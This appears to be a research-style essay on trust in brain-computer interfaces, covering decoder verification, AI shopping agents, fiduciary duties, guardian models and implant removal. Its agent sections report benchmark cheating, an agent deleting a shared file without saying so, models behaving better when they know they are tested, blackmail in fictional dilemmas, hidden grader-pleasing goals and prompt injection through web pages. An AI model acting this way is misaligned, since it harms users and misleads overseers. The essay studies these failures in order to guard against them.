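|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 11 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 years |

One failure raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so testers would need roughly 4,700 trials to support the one-in-1,000 claim. They also need to notice the failures. If they catch only 80% of them, 3,000 trials with no detected failures rule out only rates above 3 / (0.8 × 3,000), or one in 800.

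The trials must also be independent and resemble the use being verified. Three thousand sentences collected over a fortnight when the system worked well provide little evidence about how it will perform when an electrode fails. If only ten of those sentences ordered medicine, and all ten were right, the error rate for medicine orders could still be as high as 26%. Waiting for rare conditions to arise would take too long, so Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend stress tests in which researchers remove recording channels, add noise or shift the timing. These tests can show whether the system's confidence falls as its performance worsens, but not how often failures occur at home.

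### Explanations shown to users

Another approach is to show users part of how the AI works. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested this with 80 people who each wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot. About half saw a chart of the personality their instructions would probably produce, with traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy.

The chart came from the language model's internal activity. For each trait, the researchers averaged the activity during responses that showed the trait, did the same for responses that showed its opposite, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The score for a trait was how far the user's instructions moved the model's activity in that direction. Kunz and colleagues used much the same method to find the "motor-intent" dimension in the brain.

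People's own predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. They expected more honesty and empathy than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy. After ten minutes with their chatbots, those who had seen the chart reported more trust than the others (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale). They also rated the chart as very helpful. But they were no more confident than the others that they could predict unintended behaviour, they did not revise their instructions more often, and the two groups' chatbots ended up with similar personalities.

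The chart therefore seems to have raised trust in chatbots that were no more trustworthy. The evidence is modest, because the difference was only just significant (p = 0.042) and the change in trust from before to after the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups. The chart could also have been wrong. When the researchers checked the scores against instructions written to express each trait at five levels, the hallucination scores followed those levels only weakly. The chart was still useful to some people. One participant saw that honesty ranked low despite explicit instructions, and the chatbot then gave false information.

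A speech BCI could similarly display how much of each word came from neural evidence and how much from the language prior. Users would probably like this display, but that would not show that it helped them. A better test would be to have users predict which of another person's decoded sentences were wrong, with and without the display. If the display did not improve their predictions, any extra trust it produced would be unwarranted.

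### When a general-purpose agent acts

An agent can misbehave even when the decoder has decoded the user's intent perfectly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

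The tests cover 20 models and 25 scenarios. The results below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
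| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

None of the scenarios involved a BCI, so these percentages do not predict how often an agent would fail a user with an implant. But differences this large make the choice of agent a safety decision. Neuralink's demonstration used a Grok agent, and the company would need to test the exact version it supplies on the tasks its users request. Some models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt agents into cheating, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark.

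Agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If a BCI company has one agent search for a product, another fill in the form and a third pay, it needs to test all three together.

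Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute for checking. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a series of British government cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts. When testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, used another AI model to look for cheating and treats its results as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases. For a user with a brain-computer interface (BCI), the email provider's list of sent messages and the bank's list of payments are better evidence than the agent's summary.

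### Updates and attacks

A test result applies only to the version tested. If a supplier replaced Gemini 4 Neon with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cheating rate in Gray Swan's scenarios would rise from 8.0% to 62.8%, and the user's screen might look the same. Each update also restarts the count of flawless trials. A user who writes 270 sentences a day and gets a new version every 30 days will complete about 8,100 sentences with each version, too few to rule out failure rates below about one in 2,700.

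A device can at least confirm which version of the software is installed. The developer computes a fingerprint of the tested file and signs it with a secret key, and the device runs a file only if its fingerprint and signature match. This protects against tampering and accidental substitution, but it does not show that the signed version works. It also does not cover an agent that runs on a company's servers, because the user's device cannot inspect the file there. In that case, the supplier could commit to a fixed version, and an auditor could send the agent the same test requests at intervals to look for changes.

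Decoders that adapt to drift are harder to verify because they are meant to change. Khajehnejad and colleagues consider it unresolved how continual learning can comply with rules that require approval for changes to a medical device. They expect early products to favour locked versions, cautious updates and explicit recalibration. Harrell's system tested every update before adopting it, but a bug in the refitting code still reduced his accuracy. Replaying a fixed set of old recordings through each update would help expose such a fault, but unless the test also included recent recordings, it could reject an update that had correctly adapted to new signals.

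Rare failures matter more when attackers can search for inputs that cause them. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a pharmacy's web page for an agent to send the user's diagnosis to another address. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. At 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Limits on what the agent can do, such as a block on sending medical details to new recipients, still protect the user after an attack gets past the model's safeguards.

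Tests of the decoder would also miss an update that secretly copied the user's brain recordings to another server, because the decoder's output would not change. To detect this, someone would have to inspect the code or monitor the data leaving the device. Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend decoding on the device wherever feasible. This would make monitoring easier, because raw recordings would not routinely need to leave the device.

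## Whose interests the system serves

A system can interpret a user's brain signals correctly and then use the result against them. For example, a shopping agent connected to a woman's brain implant might estimate when she is tired, and usually be right. It could use the estimate to ask whether an expensive order should wait until morning, or to show her offers when she is tired and more likely to give in.

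If the agent targets its offers to times when a user is tired, a more accurate decoder does her more harm. Suppose she is tired a third of the time, and accepts 15% of offers when tired but only 5% when rested. If the agent shows her 100 offers at random times, she accepts about eight. If it shows all 100 when it classifies her as tired, and it classifies both states correctly 80% of the time, she accepts about 12. With perfect classification she accepts 15. The decoder would score higher on an accuracy test as the harm increased, and she would have confirmed every purchase herself.

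### Help and manipulation

A system manipulates someone when it influences their choice by exploiting a weakness in how they are deciding, instead of giving them a reason or a better chance to think. This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent trained to maximise sales could learn by trial and error that people are more likely to buy when their brain signals show certain patterns, such as those of tiredness, even if no engineer told it to look for them.

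Whether the agent delays a purchase or brings it forward doesn't settle whether it is helping her.

| What the agent does when she is tired | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Says she seems tired and asks if she would rather decide tomorrow | Help, since she can say no |
| Silently holds her order until morning | Not help, even if it means she spends less, because it overrides her command and she may miss a sale |
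| Shows her a sofa that earns the maker a commission | Manipulation |
| Reminds her to reorder medicine that runs out tomorrow, before she falls asleep | Help, though it brings a purchase forward |

The medicine reminder is harder to judge if the maker earns a commission on that too. Auditors could replay the same recordings with the commission set to zero and see whether the agent still gave the reminder at the same moment. If it did, the commission probably did not determine the timing. They would also need to check which pharmacy the agent recommended.

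There is little direct evidence of manipulation through a BCI. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that subtle changes to BCI feedback can bias users' decisions without their awareness, but they cite a law journal article and a policy report for this, not an experiment. The finding that music listeners' ratings moved towards a recommender's predictions is closer evidence, although the recommender did not use brain signals to choose those predictions. The shopping agent is a more realistic worry than a system that implants new desires, because it only has to estimate roughly how tired the user is and control when offers appear.

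### From information fiduciaries to fiduciary AI

The law already imposes fiduciary duties on doctors and lawyers because they learn intimate facts about patients and clients who can't easily judge their work. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed extending similar duties to digital companies such as Facebook and Google, which he called "information fiduciaries". He also hoped that basing privacy laws on these duties would help the laws survive free-speech challenges under the US Constitution.

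Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply Balkin's idea to BCIs, whose users are even less able to check what a company infers about them. They propose imposing the duties on the company by law and building them into the software. Their model statute would make any business that handles neural data a "Fiduciary Data Controller". The business could not use or monetise the data in ways that conflict with the consumer's best interests, and could share it only for the consumer's benefit and with explicit consent. It would also have to make substantial AI decisions explainable, so that regulators, auditors or consumers could tell whose interests those decisions served.

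They translate the three traditional duties into requirements for designers. The shopping examples are invented.

| Duty | What it requires | What it would mean for the shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Never put profit or third parties above the user's welfare, and disclose facts that might affect the system's service to the user | It does not time offers to her tiredness, and it tells her about any commission |
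| Care | Design, test and monitor the system competently, and support the user's ability to make informed decisions | Engineers check whether she buys more when tired, as well as whether the decoder is accurate |
| Confidentiality | Expose as little revealing brain data as possible, and share it only under narrow conditions the user has agreed to | The estimate of her tiredness stays on her device, and shops never receive it |

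Transparency and privacy technology don't guarantee loyalty. The agent could explain exactly why it showed her the sofa, encrypt all her data, and still use her tiredness to sell her the sofa.

### How a guardian model would work

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose using two models. A base model would decode the brain signals and propose an action or a data transfer. A separate "guardian model" would compare each proposal with the fiduciary rules and allow, block or redirect it. This guardian would check whether an action is loyal to the user, unlike Kim and Parker Jones's GUARDIAN, a monitor for brain-controlled robots that checks whether a command is reliable and physically safe.

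Suppose the base model proposes to show the woman an offer for a sofa at eleven at night. The guardian would need a record showing that the agent had classified her as tired, that this had affected the timing, and that the maker would earn a commission. The proposal "show offer" alone would give it no grounds to block the offer. Even with the full record, a single late offer might be a coincidence, and the disloyalty might become clear only after a month of such offers. A guardian that checks each action separately would therefore miss some manipulation, which is a reason to combine it with the continuous monitoring that Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend.

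They suggest training the guardian in simulated situations, such as a request to share neural data. Ethicists, doctors and lawyers would grade its decisions, and engineers would adjust it to earn better grades. It could also learn by observing how professionals handle sensitive brain data. Both kinds of training would use a fixed set of written principles, such as never exposing a user's brain data without consent. The approach borrows from Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic in which a model evaluates responses against written principles.

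Some protections would not depend on the judgement of either the guardian or the base model. Software restrictions could prevent the base model from sending raw recordings anywhere. Engineers could also try to prove mathematically that the system cannot break the most important rules. Such proofs suit a rule like "raw data never leaves the device" much better than "act in her best interests", which has no exact definition.

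The hardware needs similar restrictions. Manufacturers increasingly assemble processors from chiplets, small components that may come from different suppliers. A compromised chiplet could copy a user's data or bias the output even if both models worked perfectly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore want engineers to limit what each component can access and to verify the communication between them.

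They do not expect technical safeguards to be enough, because developers can change them under financial pressure. They want independent ethics boards, legal penalties, changes to how companies are run, and international coordination. A board with experts in neuroscience could look for patterns of nudging that automated checks miss.

### Duties to users and duties to shareholders

The best-known criticism of Balkin's proposal comes from two other legal scholars. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, agree that dominant platforms do harm but doubt that fiduciary duties are the right response. Khan and Pozen's *Symposium* post summarises their argument about Facebook:

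1. Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders.
2. What is good for users is often bad for shareholders, because advertisers are the only customers who pay.
3. A duty to users would therefore divide the directors' loyalties.
4. The conflict could hardly be settled in users' favour without ending the advertising business that relies on their data, which Balkin did not propose to do.

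*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* gives some support to the first premise. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that the directors of Meta, Facebook's parent company, should manage it to benefit its shareholders' investments across the economy. The court held that directors' duties are specific to the firm. Directors therefore can't be expected to give up profit merely because the company's conduct costs its shareholders money elsewhere, and users who own no shares have an even weaker claim.

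The conflict is less serious if the law imposes the duty to users. Directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a statute that banned selling mood estimates would remove that option. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) defends Balkin's model against Khan and Pozen, who hold that it "could cure at most a small fraction of the problems" with online platforms. But Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, shares Khan and Pozen's complaint that the model's supporters are vague about how the duties would fit together. A law would also leave the financial incentive in place. A company that could earn $10 million from a hidden use of brain data, with a 10% chance of being caught and fined $50 million, would face an expected fine of only $5 million.

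Khan and Pozen also argue that Facebook is unlike a doctor, because a doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, while Facebook could provide a communications network without tracking anyone. This objection is weaker for a speech implant, which experts must fit to the user and which cannot work without recordings of the user's brain. It is much stronger for a free relaxation app that collects EEG to sell advertising. A company that makes its money selling implants also has less reason to exploit the data than one that depends on advertisers. But if a health insurer pays for the implant, the insurer may want to see the recordings.

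Their third point is about consent. Clients usually understand the core terms of their relationship with a lawyer, but surveys suggest that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know that it classifies their interests and traits. BCI users could be similarly unaware of what the device's maker infers about them. This is a stronger objection to relying on consent than to fiduciary duties, because a duty of loyalty can forbid a use that the user has unknowingly accepted.

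Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge the problem with incentives and suggest that BCI firms become public benefit corporations, which can legally weigh a stated purpose against shareholders' returns. The directors could still decide that a profitable use of the data was acceptable. A more demanding option is a data trust, a separate body that holds the recordings and owes its duties to users. The firm could use the data only on the trust's terms, which would make secret profiling harder if the trust controlled all the copies.

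### Who decides what is best for the user

An AI could use its duty to serve a user's best interests to justify overruling them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to share brain data with an organisation that the AI considers untrustworthy. The user has weighed the risk and decided the benefit is worth it. If the AI refuses, it protects the user's data by taking away their right to decide what happens to it.

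They would have the AI warn the user or suggest a less risky option, but not block the request. They also propose "dynamic consent", in which the AI pauses if it detects confusion or pressure, explains the choice more clearly, and proceeds once the user shows genuine understanding. A warning leaves the decision with the user, but the pause is more troubling because the user must get the AI's permission by convincing it that they understand.

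Detecting confusion would also be unreliable. Suppose a user is confused in 10 of 1,000 decisions, and a detector classifies both confused and clear-headed decisions correctly 90% of the time. It would pause nine of the confused decisions and 99 of the clear-headed ones, so 92% of its pauses would be unnecessary. Someone who speaks through an implant could have to justify their words to a machine at each pause.

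A user can avoid some of this by setting limits in advance. The woman who shops when tired might ask the agent to hold any order over $200 that she places after ten at night. If she tries to buy a $500 chair at midnight, the agent could remind her of the rule and let her cancel it with a deliberate confirmation. If she had asked for a rule that she could not cancel until morning, holding the order would still respect her earlier decision, though she should be able to specify exceptions for emergencies.

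"Best interests" is also vague enough for a company to misuse. The sofa's seller could say that a discount was good for her. A ban on any use of neural data to choose or time advertisements would be easier to audit than a general duty, because nobody would have to decide whether she needed a sofa. Some such bans would block the occasional helpful offer, but she could still look for offers herself.

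### When the guardian has the same faults

A guardian model offers more protection if it makes different mistakes from the base model. Suppose the base model proposes ten disloyal actions in every 1,000, and the guardian usually misses one disloyal action in ten. If the guardian's misses are unrelated to the base model's faults, about one of the ten gets through. But if both models have learned to overlook the same kind of manipulation, the guardian might miss five.

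The guardian and the AI it checks could share faults if developers build both from the same model or train one on the other's outputs. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied how a model trained on a "teacher" model's responses picks up unwanted traits. Removing the responses that visibly showed a trait often worked surprisingly poorly. For two traits, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, they found small sets of prompts where using a different teacher's responses removed the trait but deleting the prompts did not. A BCI company could therefore delete every manipulative example from the guardian's training data and still pass on the base model's tendency to manipulate. It would be safer to use a guardian from a different developer and test whether the two models fail on the same cases.

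The guardian might also learn what its graders like instead of what the user needs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that a model could appear to comply during evaluation and pursue something else afterwards. Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover a similar problem. One team trained a model with the hidden goal of pleasing the automated graders used in AI training, and four other teams investigated it. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model ordinary requests, did not. It adds that the artificial training documents made the cause easier to find than it might be in a real model. An ethics board that can only test a guardian through its normal interface would therefore have a poor chance of finding such a goal.

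Auditors may be able to look for hidden inferences inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to put another's internal activity into words and a third to reconstruct the activity from that description. The descriptions revealed traits the model had inferred about users, such as gender or occupation, and cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred that it was being evaluated but did not say so. If the method worked on the shopping agent, it might produce a note such as "the user is tired". However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so auditors would need to confirm such a note another way.

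They would also need to know whether the inference changed how the agent treated her. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a research plan for a separate AI system that could answer questions like this one after training on many experiments with the model it oversees. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can oversee a BCI.

### Whether loyalty carries over to new situations

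Experts could never grade a guardian on every situation a user will meet, so its loyalty has to carry over to situations it wasn't trained on. The closest evidence comes from language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 behaved in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different material.

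| Training material | Size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI's ethical reasons as well | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

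The advice data did as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, though it was about a twenty-eighth of the size and the AI in it only talked to people and had no opportunity to misbehave. It also did best on a broader set of automated tests. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave.

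In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs also reduced the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results support teaching a guardian why it should not exploit a tired user, as well as showing it examples of refusals. They also suggest that some values can carry over from conversations to actions.

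But 19% is still a high rate of blackmail, and the dilemmas were fictional. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test, and they do not expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. That is a serious limitation for a shopping agent whose maker rewards it for sales.

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the experiments, which found that some kinds of training carried over much better than others. Lindsey is describing wider experience with models whose training already includes methods like these, so developers can't assume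 that success in one set of tests will extend to everything else.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes recent incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A guardian with the same weakness could rationalize approving a sale. Its stated reasons may not reveal this, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

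None of this work involved brain signals. A developer could test a guardian more directly by training it on some kinds of disloyalty and checking whether it blocks others. For example, it might learn from cases about selling recordings and sharing diagnoses, then face an agent that times offers for when the user is tired or drafts replies that favour a sponsor. If it blocked only the kinds it had trained on, its high training score would be weak evidence of how well it would protect a user at home.

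### Obedience, non-interference and loyalty

Since loyalty is hard to define and to train, a developer might prefer a weaker standard, such as obedience or non-interference. Obedience requires the system to carry out the user's instructions and respect any limits they set. Non-interference also requires it not to influence the user's choices or mental state except as they have asked. The standards require different behavior in some of the cases above.

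| Case | Obedience | Non-interference | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent times offers to the user's tiredness | Permitted unless she has forbidden it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The maker secretly sells mood estimates to an insurer | Permitted unless she has forbidden it | Permitted if it does not influence her | Forbidden |
| She orders an expensive chair when tired | Place the order | Place the order | Mention the concern, then let her decide |
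| She tells the agent to pay a bill that looks fraudulent | Pay it | Pay it | Warn her first |

Requiring the system to obey its user protects her from an AI that acts on its own judgment of her welfare. But she can't forbid a kind of inference she has never heard of, and a company could count a clause in its terms of service as her permission.

Non-interference deals with the late-night offers without requiring anyone to judge whether a purchase is good for her. But it would let the agent say nothing while she paid a fraudster, and it barely covers data that a company uses elsewhere. It also needs an exception for devices meant to change mental states, such as a sleep band or a brain stimulator, and the exception must cover only the change the user agreed to.

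Different parts of a BCI can follow different standards. A speech decoder should obey the user, because a decoder that softened her angry sentence for her own good would keep her from saying what she meant. An agent that spends her money should usually obey her too, but it should warn her about a likely fraud and not interfere with her moods. The company that holds her recordings should owe her loyalty, since she can't give instructions about uses of the data that she doesn't know are possible.

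## What users depend on beyond the software

Even a company that is loyal to its users can run out of money. Someone with a brain implant needs people to repair its hardware and update its software for as long as they use it. They also need a clinic that will perform surgery if something goes wrong, and laws that hold the company to its promises after its managers or owners change.

If there is a 5% chance each year that a company stops supporting its implant, the chance that support lasts ten years is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Even a user with excellent reasons to trust the decoder's sentences could have much weaker reasons to expect that it will still produce them in ten years.

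### Six people with a seizure-warning implant

Some of the earliest evidence about living with an intelligent brain implant comes from an Australian trial in which surgeons implanted a seizure-forecasting system in 15 people with epilepsy that drugs did not control. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and an algorithm fitted to each person searched for patterns that tended to come before a seizure. A handheld device displayed the forecast so the person could take medication or move somewhere safe.

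In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of them about whether it had changed them. The researchers spoke to five in person, for about an hour each, and corresponded with the sixth by email. They asked open-ended questions and grouped the answers into three themes: living with epilepsy, feeling in control, and sense of self.

Four of the six people said the device gave them more confidence or control, and one of these four took up activities such as cricket. A fifth ignored the warnings and carried on as before. The two women at the extremes had struggled with their epilepsy in different ways.

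| | Patient 6 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy before the implant | An opponent that had brought her depression and teasing | Something she pretended did not exist |
| The device | "Like an alien at first", then part of her | "Always beeping and always red" |
| Control | She could bathe and bake safely, and decide things without worrying | She felt she had none |
| Sense of self | "With this device I found myself" | She felt ill and different all the time, and became depressed |

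Gilbert and colleagues think the warnings hurt Patient 3 because they contradicted her picture of herself. She had felt strange only during seizures before the implant, but afterwards she felt strange all day. They recommend preparing patients for such changes, and suggest that doctors may reasonably refuse the implant to people whose illness already troubles their self-image. That is a lot to conclude from one case. Patient 6 also had a painful relationship with her epilepsy, so applying the rule strictly might have excluded the person who valued the device most.

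The interviews also can't show whose trust was warranted, because they don't compare each person's feelings with the accuracy of the warnings they received. Patient 6 said that with the device "nothing could stop me", which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possibly distorted view of what she could do. Patient 3 may have been getting correct forecasts that she could not bear, or false alarms. The study shows that the same device can produce opposite reactions, but six volunteers are too few to show how common each is.

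### A device removed against its user's wishes

NeuroVista, the company behind the trial, later ran out of money, and the participants had to give up their implants. One of them, known in the literature as Patient R, did not want to. The New Yorker's profile *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* identifies a participant named Leggett, who had surgery in November 2010 and spoke of the device as a partner, saying "We became one." Patient R described the removal as losing "a part of me", according to *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026).

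Patient R may well be Patient 6, since both were in the same small trial and described merging with the device in very similar terms. If so, the interviews and the removal case describe the same woman and should not count as independent evidence.

Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, argue that taking out her implant harmed her mind as well as depriving her of equipment. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

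1. The implant was always connected to her, and she trusted its forecasts and relied on them to make decisions.
2. Something that plays this role is either part of a person's mind (the "extended" view) or an outside support on which the mind's abilities depend (the "embedded" view).
3. Removing it against her wishes therefore either took away part of her mind or disabled abilities that she had built around it.
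4. In both cases, the people who run such a trial have a duty to keep the implant working when it matters this much to the user's agency and sense of self.

They prefer the extended view, which fits how she described herself and implies stricter duties. But that view makes trust one of the conditions for counting the device as part of her mind, and someone can trust a device that forecasts badly. The embedded view avoids this problem and still supports a duty of maintenance, because a man who loses the implant he speaks through suffers a serious harm whether or not it was part of his mind.

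Cassinadri and Ienca describe the harm in terms of "neurorights", a proposed set of rights that includes mental integrity and psychological continuity. Zhao and Lin report the legal scholar Bublitz's objection that existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the main threats. The objection is about which law should apply, not whether the removal harmed her.

There is still little direct evidence about identity. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review of roughly 100 studies, found only seven that discussed identity in relation to removal. But another BCI user, quoted in slides by Gilbert, described removal much as Patient R did, comparing it to the trauma of "losing your own identity again".

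### Whether earlier consent settles the matter

Participants often agree before surgery that doctors will remove the implant when the study ends. Zhao and Lin accept that this consent can be valid, but argue that it may not settle whether removal is right years later. Nobody can know beforehand what depending on the device will be like, and by the time removal is due, the device may have become part of how the person acts.

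Zhao and Lin compare a participant's agreement to an advance directive, a document stating what treatment someone would want in future. Doctors don't normally enforce one against a patient who is still competent and has changed their mind. This comparison counts against the view that people should keep their agreements. Zhao and Lin propose asking participants at intervals whether they still agree, continuing ethical review for as long as the implant is in place, and letting people leave a study without having the device removed.

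The comparison is persuasive about surgery, because a past promise is a poor reason to operate on someone who now refuses. It is less persuasive about money, because refusing removal does not oblige a bankrupt company to write software updates. Keeping the implant may also be unsafe. *Mind the gap* notes that a deactivated implant can shift position or prevent an MRI scan, but that removing it also carries surgical risks.

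These questions now apply outside trials. In March 2026 China approved NEO, an implant that helps paralysed people move a hand. Zhao and Lin describe it as the first invasive BCI approved anywhere for clinical use. They note that Hubei Province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive BCI, and they worry that hospitals will treat removal as the default if there is no matching arrangement for keeping one.

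### The case that this dependence is ordinary

Many people depend on devices without anyone thinking their identity is at risk. Someone who needs a wheelchair to leave the house depends on it completely and is freer for having it. After interviewing patients, Gilbert (2015) reached a similar conclusion about seizure-warning implants, calling them "an indispensable feature of autonomy".

Gilbert also raised the opposite worry that year, asking in what sense a patient decides freely if an implant's forecast starts the chain of causes that leads to the decision. Sarajlic, in *Do Predictive Brain Implants Threaten Patient's Autonomy or Authenticity?*, replied that such implants do not seriously threaten self-control. A weather forecast also starts a chain of causes, but a person who takes an umbrella because of it still chooses to. The worry applies better to a device that acts without the patient's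 approval than to one that gives a warning.

*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* separates two meanings of autonomy: independence, which means not needing others, and self-determination, which means governing one's own actions. Needing the device made Patient 6 less independent, but she became more self-determining because she could choose to take a bath.

People with older implants already face this trade-off. *Health Literacy in the Context of Implant Care* quotes a cochlear implant user who got one implant in 2012 but delayed the second until 2020, partly for fear of becoming dependent on the technology. Another user pointed out that unhappy users can't simply switch to a competitor, so they have to hope their manufacturer keeps up.

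A BCI can make its users worse at judging how reliable it is. Zhao and Lin describe interviews with nine BCI users who tended to blame themselves when the system made an error. One described getting "cross with myself" over a wrong command, assuming poor concentration had caused it. Gilbert's slides describe a paralysed user whose muscle stimulator sometimes moved him without a command, and who couldn't tell whether he or the computer had made the mistake. People who blame themselves for a decoder's faults will trust it more than they should, and engineers may never hear about the faults.

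It is ordinary for a person to depend on a device that works. Patient R's case is disturbing because her relationship with her device ended over a company's finances, and she could neither prevent this nor replace what she lost. A user therefore needs to know what will happen to the device when the trial ends or if the company fails.

### Who keeps an implant running

At present, ongoing support for an implant often depends on luck. Lázaro Muñoz (2026) reports that insurers frequently refuse to pay for the maintenance of experimental implants. Patients must then pay for it themselves or rely on whatever workaround their doctors and researchers can arrange. Manufacturers may also stop making compatible parts. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* uses the term "deprivation harms" for what follows when someone loses a restored ability or a severe illness returns.

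People who build implants disagree about who is to blame when participants lose their devices at the end of a trial. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one developer recalled the shock of a paralysed man who trained for a long time to use an exoskeleton and then had to give it up when the trial ended. Another called this a grey area, because researchers tell participants many times that they may get no personal benefit. But that warning covers the possibility that a device won't work, so it is a weaker excuse for withdrawing a device that does.

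Ethics committees could settle the question of removal before surgery, but they don't always raise it. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* found that Dutch committees seldom discussed removal when they reviewed studies of neural implants. The two BCI studies in the sample were exceptions, and in both the discussion included letting participants decide whether to keep using the device.

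*Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* recommends that committees estimate the costs of maintenance, removal and psychological support before a study begins, and protect participants against the manufacturer's bankruptcy. Because a bankrupt manufacturer could not keep its promises, the money would have to be held in a separate fund, and someone else would need to have the designs and the software.

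Long-term use needs more than money to be safe. Tu (2026) reviewed the safety evidence for several types of implanted BCI and found small, sometimes overlapping groups of patients, incomplete long-term monitoring and little information from removed devices. A clinic that offers ten years of care is therefore promising to manage risks that researchers have not yet measured well.

### What trial participants are asking for

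On November 10, 2026, the BCI Pioneers Coalition published *OUR BCI*, a set of proposals from people who have had these implants. Ian Burkhart, who founded the coalition, developed the project with Amanda van Beinum, a sociologist at York University, and Jennifer Chandler, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. Three other participants, Galen Buckwalter, Scott Imbrie and Buz Chmielewski, also led the project. The group held online discussions over a year. The academics organised and helped draft the text, but its authority is meant to come from the participants' experience.

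Burkhart's history explains several of the demands. A diving accident in 2010 paralysed him from the chest down, and an implant with 96 electrodes later let him move his arm again, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. He went to the laboratory two or three days a week, for four hours at a time. In 2021, after seven and a half years, surgeons removed the implant because of an infection, and he lost the movement he had regained.

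The recommendations cover 13 areas, roughly in the order a participant meets them. They begin with access to information about trials and with eligibility, and include informed consent, compensation, the privacy of brain data and care after the trial. For example, the coalition wants candidates to learn how to judge a trial's surgical support, financial protections and plans for when it ends, and to be able to contact people who have already taken part.

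The coalition wants researchers to treat brain recordings as the participant's personal information. It says participants should be able to see their data whenever they want, and no embargo or nondisclosure agreement should stop them from showing it to their own doctors. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, told The Debrief that he did not feel he owned his data. He supposed he should leave the study if he didn't want the company to have it. Leaving would stop new recordings but also end the study's support for his implant.

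After a trial, researchers should maintain the devices for a "reasonable period", give people plenty of time to prepare for any removal, and set aside extra money for those who need the surgery.

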